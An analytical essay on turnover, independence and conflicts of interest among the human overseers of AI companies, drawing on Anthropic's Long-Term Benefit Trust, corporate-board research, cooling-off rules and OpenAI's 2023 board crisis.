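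The Oversight Board has also handled some departures in ways that protect continuity. Kiai kept working for several months after the Board announced he was leaving, which gave him time to hand over his work. When Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell reached the six-year limit for co-chairs in 2026, they stayed on as ordinary members for their third and final terms. Carozza and San Martín announced this alongside the departure of Evelyn Aswad, a founding member and co-chair for three years. The Board therefore kept the experience of two of the three co-chairs who stepped down at around the same time.

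A trustee who leaves to join the company or the government can rarely give much notice. Cuéllar had already stepped down by the time Anthropic announced his new job.

### A thin pool of candidates

A company that wants a credible overseer for its AI work needs someone who understands the technology, has a strong reputation, owns no stake in the company and has time for the role. People with the necessary expertise and reputation tend to get other offers, which often make it hard for them to avoid a stake in the company or find time for oversight.

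Christiano's career is the clearest example. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and then founded a nonprofit to work on the same problem. He joined the Trust at OpenAI's rival Anthropic in 2023 and left after seven months to test advanced models for the US government. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business. The Foundation's announcement describes his work at OpenAI, at his nonprofit and in government, but not his time as an Anthropic trustee.

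He remains a senior technical adviser at the government's testing centre, but will now take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the work where his expertise is most valuable. Because so few people have this kind of experience, using one of them to strengthen independent oversight at one institution can leave another short of expertise.

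The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's largest faculty, where he helped arrange access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. His successor had just spent a year on leave working with Anthropic. Another professor holds a technical post at OpenAI, and a third does AI research for Google. Cuéllar has sat on Harvard's highest governing body since 2019.

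None of these ties is improper, and Stubbs had left the advisory job before Anthropic announced his new role. But an Anthropic customer who becomes one of its overseers already has some relationship with the company. The examples come from one university, and The Harvard Crimson was looking for people with industry ties, so they can't show how many qualified people have no such ties.

The Trust seems to have widened its search by asking for less technical knowledge. Its appointees since 2023 have been a foreign policy expert, a jurist, an economist and an astrophysicist. None of them built a career researching how AI systems could escape human control, but they bring other relevant knowledge. When Fontaine, the foreign policy expert, joined, Anthropic pointed to the growing overlap between AI and national security.

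Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noticed the same gap in an online comment after Cuéllar left. He thought the Trust, with only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke remaining, was well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption but less equipped to consider alignment and loss of control. He added that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about those dangers. But being concerned about a danger doesn't make someone able to judge a company's technical evidence about it, and the Trust lost the trustee best able to do that when Christiano left.

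Anthropic's directors, who oversee its managers more closely than the trustees do, have also left over competing commitments. According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, Luke Muehlhauser left to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops guesses that he had a conflict of interest.

### From overseer to employee

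Cuéllar's departure differs from the other four because he went to work for the company he had been overseeing. When he became a trustee in January, he was planning to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 4 August that Cuéllar would instead be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

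Such moves are a concern because the hope of a job may soften a trustee's criticism beforehand. This can happen without the trustee acting dishonestly or even noticing. They might ask one fewer question about a safety report, or accept a board candidate they would otherwise have opposed, and outsiders would not see it.

Money adds to the incentive. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trustees were paid only for their time and service. That rule keeps a trustee's income from depending on the company's success, but it no longer applies to a trustee who becomes an employee, and technology companies commonly pay senior staff partly in shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, so even a small stake could matter a great deal to a trustee who may own none. Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's job does not give his pay.

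One reply to this worry is that expertise has moved inside the company, where it may do more good. A trustee learns about Anthropic from occasional briefings and documents, while an executive works there every day and can raise an objection before managers have made up their minds. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she looked forward to seeing Cuéllar put his principles to work at the company.

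This reply would be stronger if he had taken a job that involved checking Anthropic's conduct. He mainly deals with governments and the public on the company's behalf. He may well use the role to argue for caution, but he now answers to the managers whom the Trust is meant to hold to account, and they can presumably dismiss him. He is no longer independent by the standard used for board members, which is normal for an executive.

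The other reply is that Cuéllar gave up his seat, which kept him from overseeing his own employer. Resigning fully resolves the conflict after the move, but it cannot resolve the earlier one, which begins when a trustee starts to want the job, or at the latest when the two sides start to discuss it.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement when those job discussions began. The Trust made at least two important appointments while Cuéllar was a trustee. It put Vas Narasimhan on Anthropic's board in April and chose Bernanke as a trustee in July, weeks before Cuéllar left. Neither decision is in doubt if the discussions began in late July, but if they began in the spring, an outsider could reasonably ask whether he had told his colleagues. There is no evidence of a problem, but Anthropic could have settled the question by giving the date.

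A disclosure rule would help and have almost no downside. A trustee who began discussing a job with Anthropic would immediately tell the other trustees, then stay out of decisions that affect the company until they had turned the job down or resigned. US law has a similar rule for federal officials, who may not work on matters that affect the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. But a disclosure rule couldn't cover a trustee who is only hoping for an offer.

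### Cooling-off rules and the evidence from auditing

A cooling-off rule makes people wait between overseeing an organisation and working for it. The best-known example is in auditing, where outside accountants sometimes go on to work for a company whose accounts they checked. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress set a one-year wait in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

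The rule bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer, or someone in an equivalent position, worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. Suppose an accountant finishes work on a client's audit in March and becomes the client's chief financial officer in June. The rule allows her to take the job, but if the next audit starts in October, her old firm cannot carry it out. The client would have to find another auditor at short notice, so both sides have a strong reason to delay the move.

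In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams tested whether such moves go along with worse accounts. Using accounts from before the Act, they compared companies that had a former partner of their own audit firm as an officer or director with companies that did not. They measured abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet moved as cash, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Researchers estimate a company's expected accruals from its sales and assets, and treat the remainder as abnormal. A large remainder can be a sign that managers have adjusted the accounts to make profits look better.

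Companies with a former audit partner had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to narrowly meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Auditors could have been more lenient with a former colleague, or the former colleague could have known how to get doubtful figures past them. But the comparison cannot establish cause, because a company that already had aggressive accounts might have more reason to hire someone from its audit firm.

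The study also addresses only part of the worry about Cuéllar's move. It covers companies after they have hired the former auditor, so it provides little evidence on whether people soften their criticism while they are still hoping for a job. The closest parallel for the Trust is the risk that the remaining trustees will trust Anthropic too readily because a former colleague is now an executive there. Shah and Fontaine served with Cuéllar for his whole time as a trustee, Bernanke for a few weeks and Stubbs not at all. Turnover deprives a board of knowledge, but it would gradually reduce this risk.

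Copying section 206 word for word would not work for an oversight board. An audit client can hire another firm for a year, but Anthropic has only one Trust, and suspending it because a trustee had joined the company would deprive the public of oversight over the company's decision. The section's list of jobs also does not clearly cover a chief global affairs officer. The simplest substitute is for the company to promise not to employ any trustee, in any role, until a year after they leave the Trust. The World Bank goes further by permanently barring former members of its Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints about the Bank's projects, from working for it.

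A waiting period could shrink an already small pool of candidates, because some would decline a seat that closed off a later job. The Trust's record suggests that this effect would be modest, since a one-year ban on joining Anthropic would have affected only one of the five departures. It would not have stopped Christiano from joining the government, and even a ban that covered rival companies would have expired before he joined OpenAI's board, at least 20 months after he left the Trust. The candidates most likely to refuse these terms are those who already hope to work for Anthropic, whose independence would be most in doubt.

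## What a director's departure reveals about a company

When someone resigns from an oversight board, outsiders often suspect trouble at the company. Voluntary boards have had too few departures for anyone to test that suspicion, so the best evidence comes from director departures at listed companies. Researchers can count thousands of these, date them from official filings and check what later happened to each company's profits, accounts and share price.

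Directors vote on a company's biggest decisions, including who runs it, and must by law act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. They receive fees and often shares, and shareholders can sue them for neglecting their duties. Advisers have no vote on these decisions and normally no such legal duty. They also see less of the business, so an adviser who leaves is less likely than a director to know of a hidden problem. Anthropic's trustees fall between the two, since they elect directors but are not directors themselves.

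### What follows a surprise departure

The main study, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015; journal version 2017), covers 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010. Directors counted as having left if they appeared in one year's proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting, but not in the next. The sample has 7,154 departures in 95,690 years of service, an exit rate of about 0.07 a year. That is close to the 0.05 for the Oversight Board's founders and far below the 0.47 for Anthropic's trustees.

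Most of these directors were retiring, so the researchers had to identify the unexpected departures. Their simplest measure counts anyone who left before the age of 70, which covers 56% of departures. The other two use a statistical model of how a director's circumstances change the chance of leaving in a given year. Being 70 or older roughly tripled that chance, a poor attendance record more than doubled it, and a recent appointment to another board raised it by 21%. A departure counted as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year was above 75%.

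The strictest measure also accounts for the company's recent results, so the departure of a director who is pushed out after a bad year does not count as a surprise. By this measure, 30% of departures were surprises. The table shows how much more often bad events happened in the 12 months after a surprise departure.

| Event | Usual frequency per company per year | Increase after a surprise departure |
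|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholders file a class action alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Share price has an extremely bad month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Expected departures did not show this pattern. After surprise departures, the companies' shares also underperformed those of companies that lost no independent directors by about 0.3 to 0.4% a month, after adjusting for the usual differences between shares. Their operating profit as a percentage of assets fell by about 0.7 percentage points more than at similar companies.

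These effects are large relative to the usual risk but small in absolute terms. About 22 companies in 100 had a bad event after a surprise departure, compared with the usual 19, so most had none of the listed events. Those events are also all financial, and the study did not test whether departures predict the unsafe products or broken promises to the public that most voluntary boards are supposed to watch for.

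The method would also be hard to transfer to technology companies' oversight boards. When Fahlenbrach and colleagues checked a random part of their sample, very few directors had left because of illness or a full-time government job. Such departures are much less unusual on oversight boards, as those of Christiano and Karlan showed. A model built on company directors would probably have classified both as surprises.

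### Foreknowledge or lost oversight

The pattern has two possible explanations. A director may see bad news coming and leave to protect their reputation or avoid the extra work. In that case, the departure is a warning, and filling the seat quickly won't fix the underlying problem. Or the company may get into trouble because it has lost someone who was keeping watch, in which case a quick replacement might prevent the harm.

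The researchers studied 124 independent directors who died in office to test whether companies do worse after a director leaves because they lose the director's oversight or because the director saw trouble coming. A death ends a director's oversight but gives outsiders no information about what the director expected to happen. If lost oversight caused the trouble, it should also follow deaths. The researchers found no statistically significant worsening of profits after deaths and no significant rise in bad events overall, and concluded that foreknowledge was the better explanation.

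That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. When the researchers used only sudden deaths, which a company cannot prepare for, the estimated increase in bad events was 3.6 percentage points. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is about as large as the 3.1-point increase the test was meant to explain. There were too few deaths to rule out that lost oversight accounts for much of the pattern. The researchers accept that a departure might cause extremely bad months in the share price.

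An outside director has a clear motive to leave early. Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010) reports this argument from a draft of the same study, which used a larger sample of 64,105 directors. An executive who resigns from the board will probably lose their job too, so they have reason to stay and fix the problem. An outside director who stays mainly risks being on the board when bad news breaks. Members of voluntary boards are in much the same position as outside directors.

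### Directors who leave in public

Some directors explain why they are leaving. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared 52 resignation announcements in the press between 1990 and 2003 with 52 cases in which an outside director left without an announcement. The announcements covered 69 directors in total, since some involved several people.

The most common reason directors gave for leaving was other professional commitments, at 33%, followed by uncooperative management, at 23%. In 13% of cases the director gave no reason. Dewally and Peck sorted the announcements into 26 "busy" cases and 26 "conflict" cases. They guessed that the unexplained departures, about seven in all, belonged under conflict because investors had reacted badly to them.

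Share prices fell by 3.1% over the three days around announcements that a director was leaving over a conflict, and did not change significantly when the director was said to be too busy. The directors in conflict cases were typically finance professionals in their mid-fifties who had served on the audit or pay committee. They left companies with falling sales and profits, where the chief executive often chaired a small board with fewer outsiders. Abnormally high accruals suggested that some managers had been making the accounts look better than they were. Directors who left quietly were about 65 and mostly seemed to be retiring.

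In the six months after a conflict announcement, the company was more likely to change its top managers, and its shares beat the market. Dewally and Peck infer that public criticism pushes the remaining directors to act. But they acknowledge that the shares may simply have been recovering from a bad spell, and that the director may have left because changes were already coming. Seven companies in the conflict group also left the stock exchange in that period, two of them by filing for bankruptcy. Dewally and Peck assumed that these companies' shares matched the market for the rest of the period, which probably makes the average recovery look better than it was.

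Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, focused on disputes. Gerdes, in a University of Alabama article about a draft of the study, also titled *Boardroom Brawls*, reports that they started with about 1,100 resignations from 1994 to 2006 with a letter from the director, and identified 181 caused by disputes. The disputes were about how the board worked, whether managers were putting themselves before shareholders, and the company's strategy or finances.

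In Agrawal and Chen's study, share prices fell significantly when news came out that a director had left over a dispute, and fell further when the director was an insider. New directors, entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers were more likely to be involved in a dispute. Operating results were poor for up to a year before and after the dispute, and the companies were more likely to lose their stock exchange listing in the following year. These results are worse than Dewally and Peck's, perhaps because Agrawal and Chen's companies were small, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out. Neither study can show how many disputes stayed private.

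### When US companies must explain a departure

US listed companies must report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, on Form 8-K. Item 5.02 of the form covers director departures. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* describes the item's two main parts. If a director resigns because of a disagreement with the company, part (a) applies and the company must describe what happened. For other departures, part (b) applies and the company need only report the departure and its date.

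Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, explain that a company must file a disclosure within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. The disclosure must name the board committees on which the director sat and briefly describe the circumstances the company believes led to the resignation. The company must also give the director a copy. The director can then write a letter saying whether the description is right, and the company must publish that letter within two business days.

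Suppose a director resigns on a Monday over how the company tests its products. The company must file a disclosure of the resignation by Friday. If it calls the departure a personal decision and receives a letter from the director correcting this the following Tuesday, it must publish the letter by Thursday. If the director doesn't write, investors see only the company's version.

From 1979, a company had to report a disagreement with a departing director only if the director described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. In August 2004, after Enron and other scandals, the SEC extended the duty to cases in which a company officer knows the reason, even without a letter. Gerdes notes that the SEC had first proposed this in 1978 but backed down when companies objected.

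Companies give very few explanations even under the stronger rule. Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 of these forms, covering 2016 to 2024, from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives, and the companies attributed only four, or 0.1%, to a disagreement. In such cases the dispute had often become public beforehand, so investors learned little from the filing.

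The true number of disputes at large companies is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. The sample covers companies that were in the index when the researchers collected the data, so it leaves out companies that had collapsed or shrunk, where disputes may have been more common. Most departures are ordinary retirements, which a company has no reason to explain.

Two cases suggest that companies leave disagreements out of the filings that announce departures. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the filing mentioned no disagreement, but the press later reported that he had objected to the company's focus on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, left in 2018 after less than a month. That filing mentioned no disagreement either, but later reports said he felt that Elon Musk and other executives had not listened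 to his concerns about taking the company private. Press reports do not prove that either man left over these disagreements, but investors would surely have wanted to know about them.

### Why directors keep quiet

Directors who resign may not give their real reasons. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that independent directors were more likely to resign when they had a strong reputation and the company was about to perform badly. The reasons they gave tended to be harmless and impossible to check. Investors reacted negatively to the resignations, but less than the companies' later results justified. The evidence that directors hide their reasons is indirect, because researchers can observe a company's later performance but not a director's motives.

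In the announcements of surprise departures that Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined, only two directors cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments.

In an earlier draft, Bar-Hava and colleagues write that a candid director could lose the value of their shares in the company, business relationships and future board seats. An overseer who owns no shares might still lose the other two. After Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, left Boeing's board in 2020 over the company's request for federal aid, her letter to the chief executive became public. Corporate Board Member's *When Resigning, Keep Board Discord Confidental* treated her departure as an example of what not to do. That is one trade magazine's opinion, but its readers are the people who fill board seats.

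The law can also make leaving risky. Eckstein and Granov describe a 2013 case in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, against three independent directors of Puda Coal. Shareholders said that the chairman had taken most of the company's assets, and that the three had resigned and left him in sole charge instead of suing to recover them. The judge did not find the directors liable, but he refused to dismiss the claim, which showed that resigning does not always end a director's responsibility. An adviser can normally leave without this worry, and so has one less reason to stay silent.

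### Confidentiality on voluntary boards

Voluntary boards have no equivalent of Item 5.02. That rule applies to the directors of listed companies, so once a company such as Anthropic goes public, the rule covers the directors the Trust elects but not the trustees. Kreps, one of those directors, resigned while Anthropic was still private, so the rule did not cover his departure.

Confidentiality terms may limit how fully members can explain a departure. The non-disclosure agreements at Axon and the Oversight Board's confidentiality rule do not stop members from saying that they disagreed with the company. But members often cannot show that an objection is serious without describing the plan or document that caused it, and a company can easily dismiss a vague complaint.

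Some secrecy is reasonable, because managers will share less with a board whose members might publish what they hear. Shareholders also seem to value discretion. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (2019) examined agreements that give activist investors a say in who sits on a company's board. Share prices beat expectations by 2.02% over five days when the agreement restricted information sharing, compared with 0.42% when it did not. But those investors could trade on what they learned, a risk that most safety advisers don't pose.

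A company could protect its product plans and still let board members explain why they left. It could promise in the board's charter to announce every departure within four business days, say whether a disagreement played a part, and publish any reply from the member. The confidentiality agreement would need an exception that lets a member describe the disagreement in general terms.

### How much a silent departure should change an outsider's mind

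Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to think about an unexplained departure. Let T mean that the company has a serious problem and S that a particular member leaves this year without explanation. Then

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the departure, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious problem. A member has a 30% chance of leaving in a year if there is one and a 20% chance if there is not. Nobody has to explain a departure, and nobody does. The chance of a problem after a silent departure is then

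0.30 × 0.10 ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.03 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14%

The departure raises the estimate from 10% to 14%, which may justify asking questions but not assuming the worst.

Now suppose that members must report a disagreement and usually do. At a troubled company, 20% of members leave citing a disagreement and 10% leave silently. At a healthy one, 1% leave citing a disagreement and 19% leave silently. The third column of the table shows the case where members have the same duty but rarely comply.

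| | No duty to explain | Duty that members usually follow | Duty that members rarely follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a silent departure if there is a serious problem | 30% | 10% | 28.5% |
| Chance of a silent departure if there is not | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Chance of a problem after a silent departure | 14.3% | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| Chance of a problem after a departure over a disagreement | Does not arise | 69% | 63% |

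If members usually follow the duty, a silent departure is mildly reassuring, because someone who had seen a serious problem would probably have mentioned it. If they rarely follow it, silence means almost the same as it would with no duty. Listed US companies look more like the last column, because few of them report disagreements. When one does, the report is strong evidence of a serious problem. The securities lawyer Aslam Rawoof, in Benesch's *Aslam Rawoof Quoted in Agenda Article on Disclosure Transparency in Corporate Governance*, says such a report would make him think that "something very significant must have happened".

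The figures from Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest that even 14% may be too high. A rise in bad events from 18.8% to about 22% multiplies the odds of one by roughly 1.2, compared with 1.5 in the invented example. Using 1.2 would raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to only about 12%. The real figure comes from a different kind of board and a different kind of trouble, so it is a rough guide at best.

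High turnover in normal times also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a warning. Suppose a serious problem adds 10 percentage points to each member's chance of leaving in a year. On a board that normally loses 5% of its members a year, about the rate for the Oversight Board's founders, that chance rises from 5% to 15%, and a silent departure raises the outsider's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 25%. On a board that normally loses 40%, which is nearer the Trust's record, the chance of leaving rises from 40% to 50%, and the same departure raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to only 12%.

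Several departures at once can reveal more than one. In Dewally and Peck's conflict cases, directors typically resigned alongside others. Under the first set of invented numbers, two silent and independent departures would raise the estimate to 20%. But departures on the same day are seldom independent. Two members may leave together because they share a grievance or because their terms ended together, as Anthropic said of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson. If a company publishes when terms end, outsiders can at least check the second explanation.

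## Who fills an empty seat

When a board member leaves, on good terms or bad, someone has to choose a replacement. Managers who have no power to remove a critic can wait for the critic to leave and then pick a more agreeable successor. How much this matters depends on how often members leave and who chooses their replacements.

### How quickly newcomers take over

Suppose every seat has the same probability h of changing hands in a year, and someone fills it at once. The chance that the original holder is still there is 1 − h after one year, (1 − h)² after two and (1 − h)^t after t years. The expected share of seats held by newcomers is therefore

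1 − (1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance that a seat changes hands (h) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Years until newcomers hold half the seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 19% | 13.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 3.1 |
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 78% | 87% | 1.4 |

The top row is close to the record of the Oversight Board's founders, and the bottom row is close to that of Anthropic's trustees. The trustees left at a rate of 0.47 per year of service, which means a given trustee has about a 37% chance of leaving within a year.

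These figures are averages, and small boards can differ widely from them. On a five-seat board with h at 40%, newcomers would hold an average of 3.2 seats after two years, but the original members would still have a one-in-four chance of keeping their majority.

The formula also assumes that h stays constant and that members leave independently of one another. In practice, members often leave together because their terms end on the same date or they resign as a group, as nine did at Axon. It doesn't matter whether newcomers leave faster than founders, because replacing one newcomer with another doesn't change the share. The formula assumes that each seat is filled immediately, but seats often stay empty for a time, which has its own effects.

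### Managers, outsiders or fellow members

The formula shows how fast the board's membership changes, but not who chooses the new members. The next table shows how many seats people chosen by the company's managers would hold after two years in the 40% case.

| Who chooses successors | If managers chose none of the original members | If managers chose all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 64% | 100% |
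| Managers and members, half each | 32% | 68% |
| Members alone, or an outside body | 0% | 36% |

Companies usually choose a new board's first members, so the right-hand column is more realistic. If members or outsiders choose the successors, turnover makes such a board more independent because it replaces the people the company chose. Rapid turnover can therefore increase independence even though it harms continuity.

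The table counts only direct choices. It leaves out indirect influence, such as the duty of Anthropic's trustees to consult the company about new trustees. It also leaves out members' tendency to choose people like themselves, which can let a company's first choices keep shaping the board after those first members have left.

Managers have the advantage of knowing what the work involves, and they can approach candidates quickly. An outside body, such as a scientific academy or a group of charities, has no reason to protect the managers, but it may also have little reason to search hard for a good candidate. If the company pays the outside body to choose members, that body becomes dependent on the company too. Existing members know the work and have a stake in the board's reputation, which is probably why both the Oversight Board and the Trust chose them to fill empty seats.

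### What happens when a chief executive's appointees fill a board

No one has tested these three methods on voluntary oversight boards, but researchers have studied boards of directors that gain new members under a sitting chief executive. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They reasoned that these directors are more likely to feel loyal to the chief executive, who has a say in nearly all nominations.

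A study of the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, found that from 1996 to 2010 the average board had about ten members, 47% of whom had joined under the current chief executive. By the usual definition, 69% of directors were independent, but about half of those had also joined under the current chief executive.

A board is normally more likely to dismiss its chief executive when the company's shares do badly. The clearest result is that this link weakened by about two-thirds when the share of co-opted directors rose by one standard deviation, which is about three seats on a ten-seat board. The link almost vanished when every director was co-opted. The share of directors who were formally independent made no significant difference.

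Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, and their pay was no more closely tied to results. Their companies spent more on buildings, equipment and other physical assets. Coles and colleagues see this spending as a sign that managers could pursue growth for its own sake, though higher investment is not always wasteful.

Independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive were associated with the opposite pattern: lower pay for the chief executive, less investment, and a stronger link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal. Formal independence alone therefore seems a poor guide to how closely a director will watch management.

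These patterns do not prove that co-option causes weak oversight, because companies in trouble might recruit different directors. Coles and colleagues tried to address this by using a 2002 rule change, when the main US stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones, so a reform meant to strengthen boards also gave some chief executives more directors who had joined during their tenure. This raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the companies' recent performance, and the results were broadly the same.

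The dismissal result still has weak points. The researchers could not see which chief executives had been forced out, so they counted any who left before age 60 as forced out. Their main model used only 2,152 yearly observations because it had to exclude companies that never had such a departure. In the same model, co-option was associated with more forced departures overall, even though it weakened the link between those departures and poor company results. One likely reason is that co-option starts near zero under a new chief executive and tends to rise until that person leaves.

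Later research is divided. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found that co-opted boards adopt more rules that make it hard for an outside buyer to take over the company and replace its managers. They also link co-opted directors to higher executive pay and poor financial results. By contrast, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes both lines of argument.

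The favourable findings offer little reassurance for a safety board. Protecting managers from the consequences of a failed experiment may help a company develop a new product, but an oversight board exists partly to make managers worry about how the risks they take could affect other people.

The co-option measure also needs changing before anyone applies it to these boards. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so every trustee has joined during his time as chief executive and the Trust's score would always be 100%. For a company still run by its founder, the useful figure is the share of members whom managers chose or could have blocked.

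### Directors who depend on a controlling shareholder

Founders who control most of a company's votes have more direct power over its directors. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, the law professors Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue that independent directors at such companies have weak incentives to protect other investors, because the controlling shareholder normally decides whether they join the board and whether they stay. A director with no family or business ties to the founder may still know that they could lose their seat by opposing the founder.

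Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving public investors a decisive or at least substantial say in electing or keeping some of the independent directors. These "enhanced-independence" directors would play a central role in vetting decisions on which the interests of the controlling shareholder and public investors conflict, such as buying a business that the company's founder owns. Bebchuk and Hamdani set out a range of election rules so that lawmakers can choose how much power to give each side. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) build on the idea in work on the wider problems of controlled companies.

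This argument from incentives also applies to any board whose members need managers' approval to stay. The remedy is harder to copy because a company has a register of shareholders who can vote, while no such register exists of the people an AI safety board is supposed to protect. Some institution would have to choose members on their behalf.

Appointment and reappointment also need separate protection. If outsiders choose a member but the company decides whether to renew the appointment, it can still reward silence with another term. With only reappointment protected, managers could still choose someone who already agrees with them and whom they would never need to pressure.

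### When members choose their own successors

Self-selection deals with both problems by taking managers out of the decision. Its main drawback is that the first members' outlook can persist for a long time. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who calls the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He says the founders' role in picking the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

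A board's range of views can narrow even when everyone follows the rules. On a hypothetical five-seat board, three members think their company releases products at a reasonable speed, and two think it moves too fast. If one of the two critics leaves, the other side has a 3–1 majority and can appoint a fourth member who agrees with it. If one of the three leaves, the board splits 2–2 and neither side can appoint anyone. Without a compromise, no single departure gives the critics another seat. Requiring a two-thirds vote wouldn't help them, because three of four votes is enough.

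Some narrowing may have happened at Anthropic, judging by the directors its trustees have chosen. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan heads Novartis and Jay Kreps led the data company Confluent. Chris Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors before working in the White House (Anthropic, 2026). All four held senior posts at large companies, and none is an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

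There is a reasonable case for these choices. Overseeing the managers of a very large company takes people who know how such companies work, and Narasimhan has spent years getting medicines approved by safety regulators. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pattern reflects the trustees' own preferences or the views of the managers they consult.

A board can limit the narrowing by reserving seats for people with particular expertise, or by asking an outside group to propose candidates but making the final choice itself. The 2–2 split is harder to prevent, and something like it happened at OpenAI.

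### OpenAI's three empty seats

At the start of 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had nine directors and chose its own members. Three left within months, none of them publicly in protest. Reid Hoffman, an investor, left to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president.

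The six remaining directors did not replace those who had left. In November of that year, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the directors had considered four candidates for one of the seats but failed to agree, and that the stalemate had deepened the divisions on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

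The four directors were a majority on a board of six. If the three vacant seats had been filled, the four would have needed support from at least one more director. The vacancies lowered the number of directors who had to agree with the complaints against Altman, though they did not create those complaints.

Sworn testimony supports the idea that the board's make-up mattered. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. He also said he had written a long memo accusing Altman of repeated lying, and had relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. This is one participant's account, given two years later, and Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal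 within days of it.

The two sides disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was justified. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information for years, and that directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. Altman said in March 2024 that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the matter with more grace.

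OpenAI's new board commissioned a law firm to review the events and published a summary. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. As Stokel-Walker notes, the firm attributed the decision to remove him to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company had removed three directors focused on safety and that Altman and Brockman then seemed to be "consolidating power". He added that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes.

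Altman returned within four days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The two sides negotiated a new board of three. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman agreed to stay off the board at first. In March 2024 the board added three more outsiders and gave Altman his seat back.

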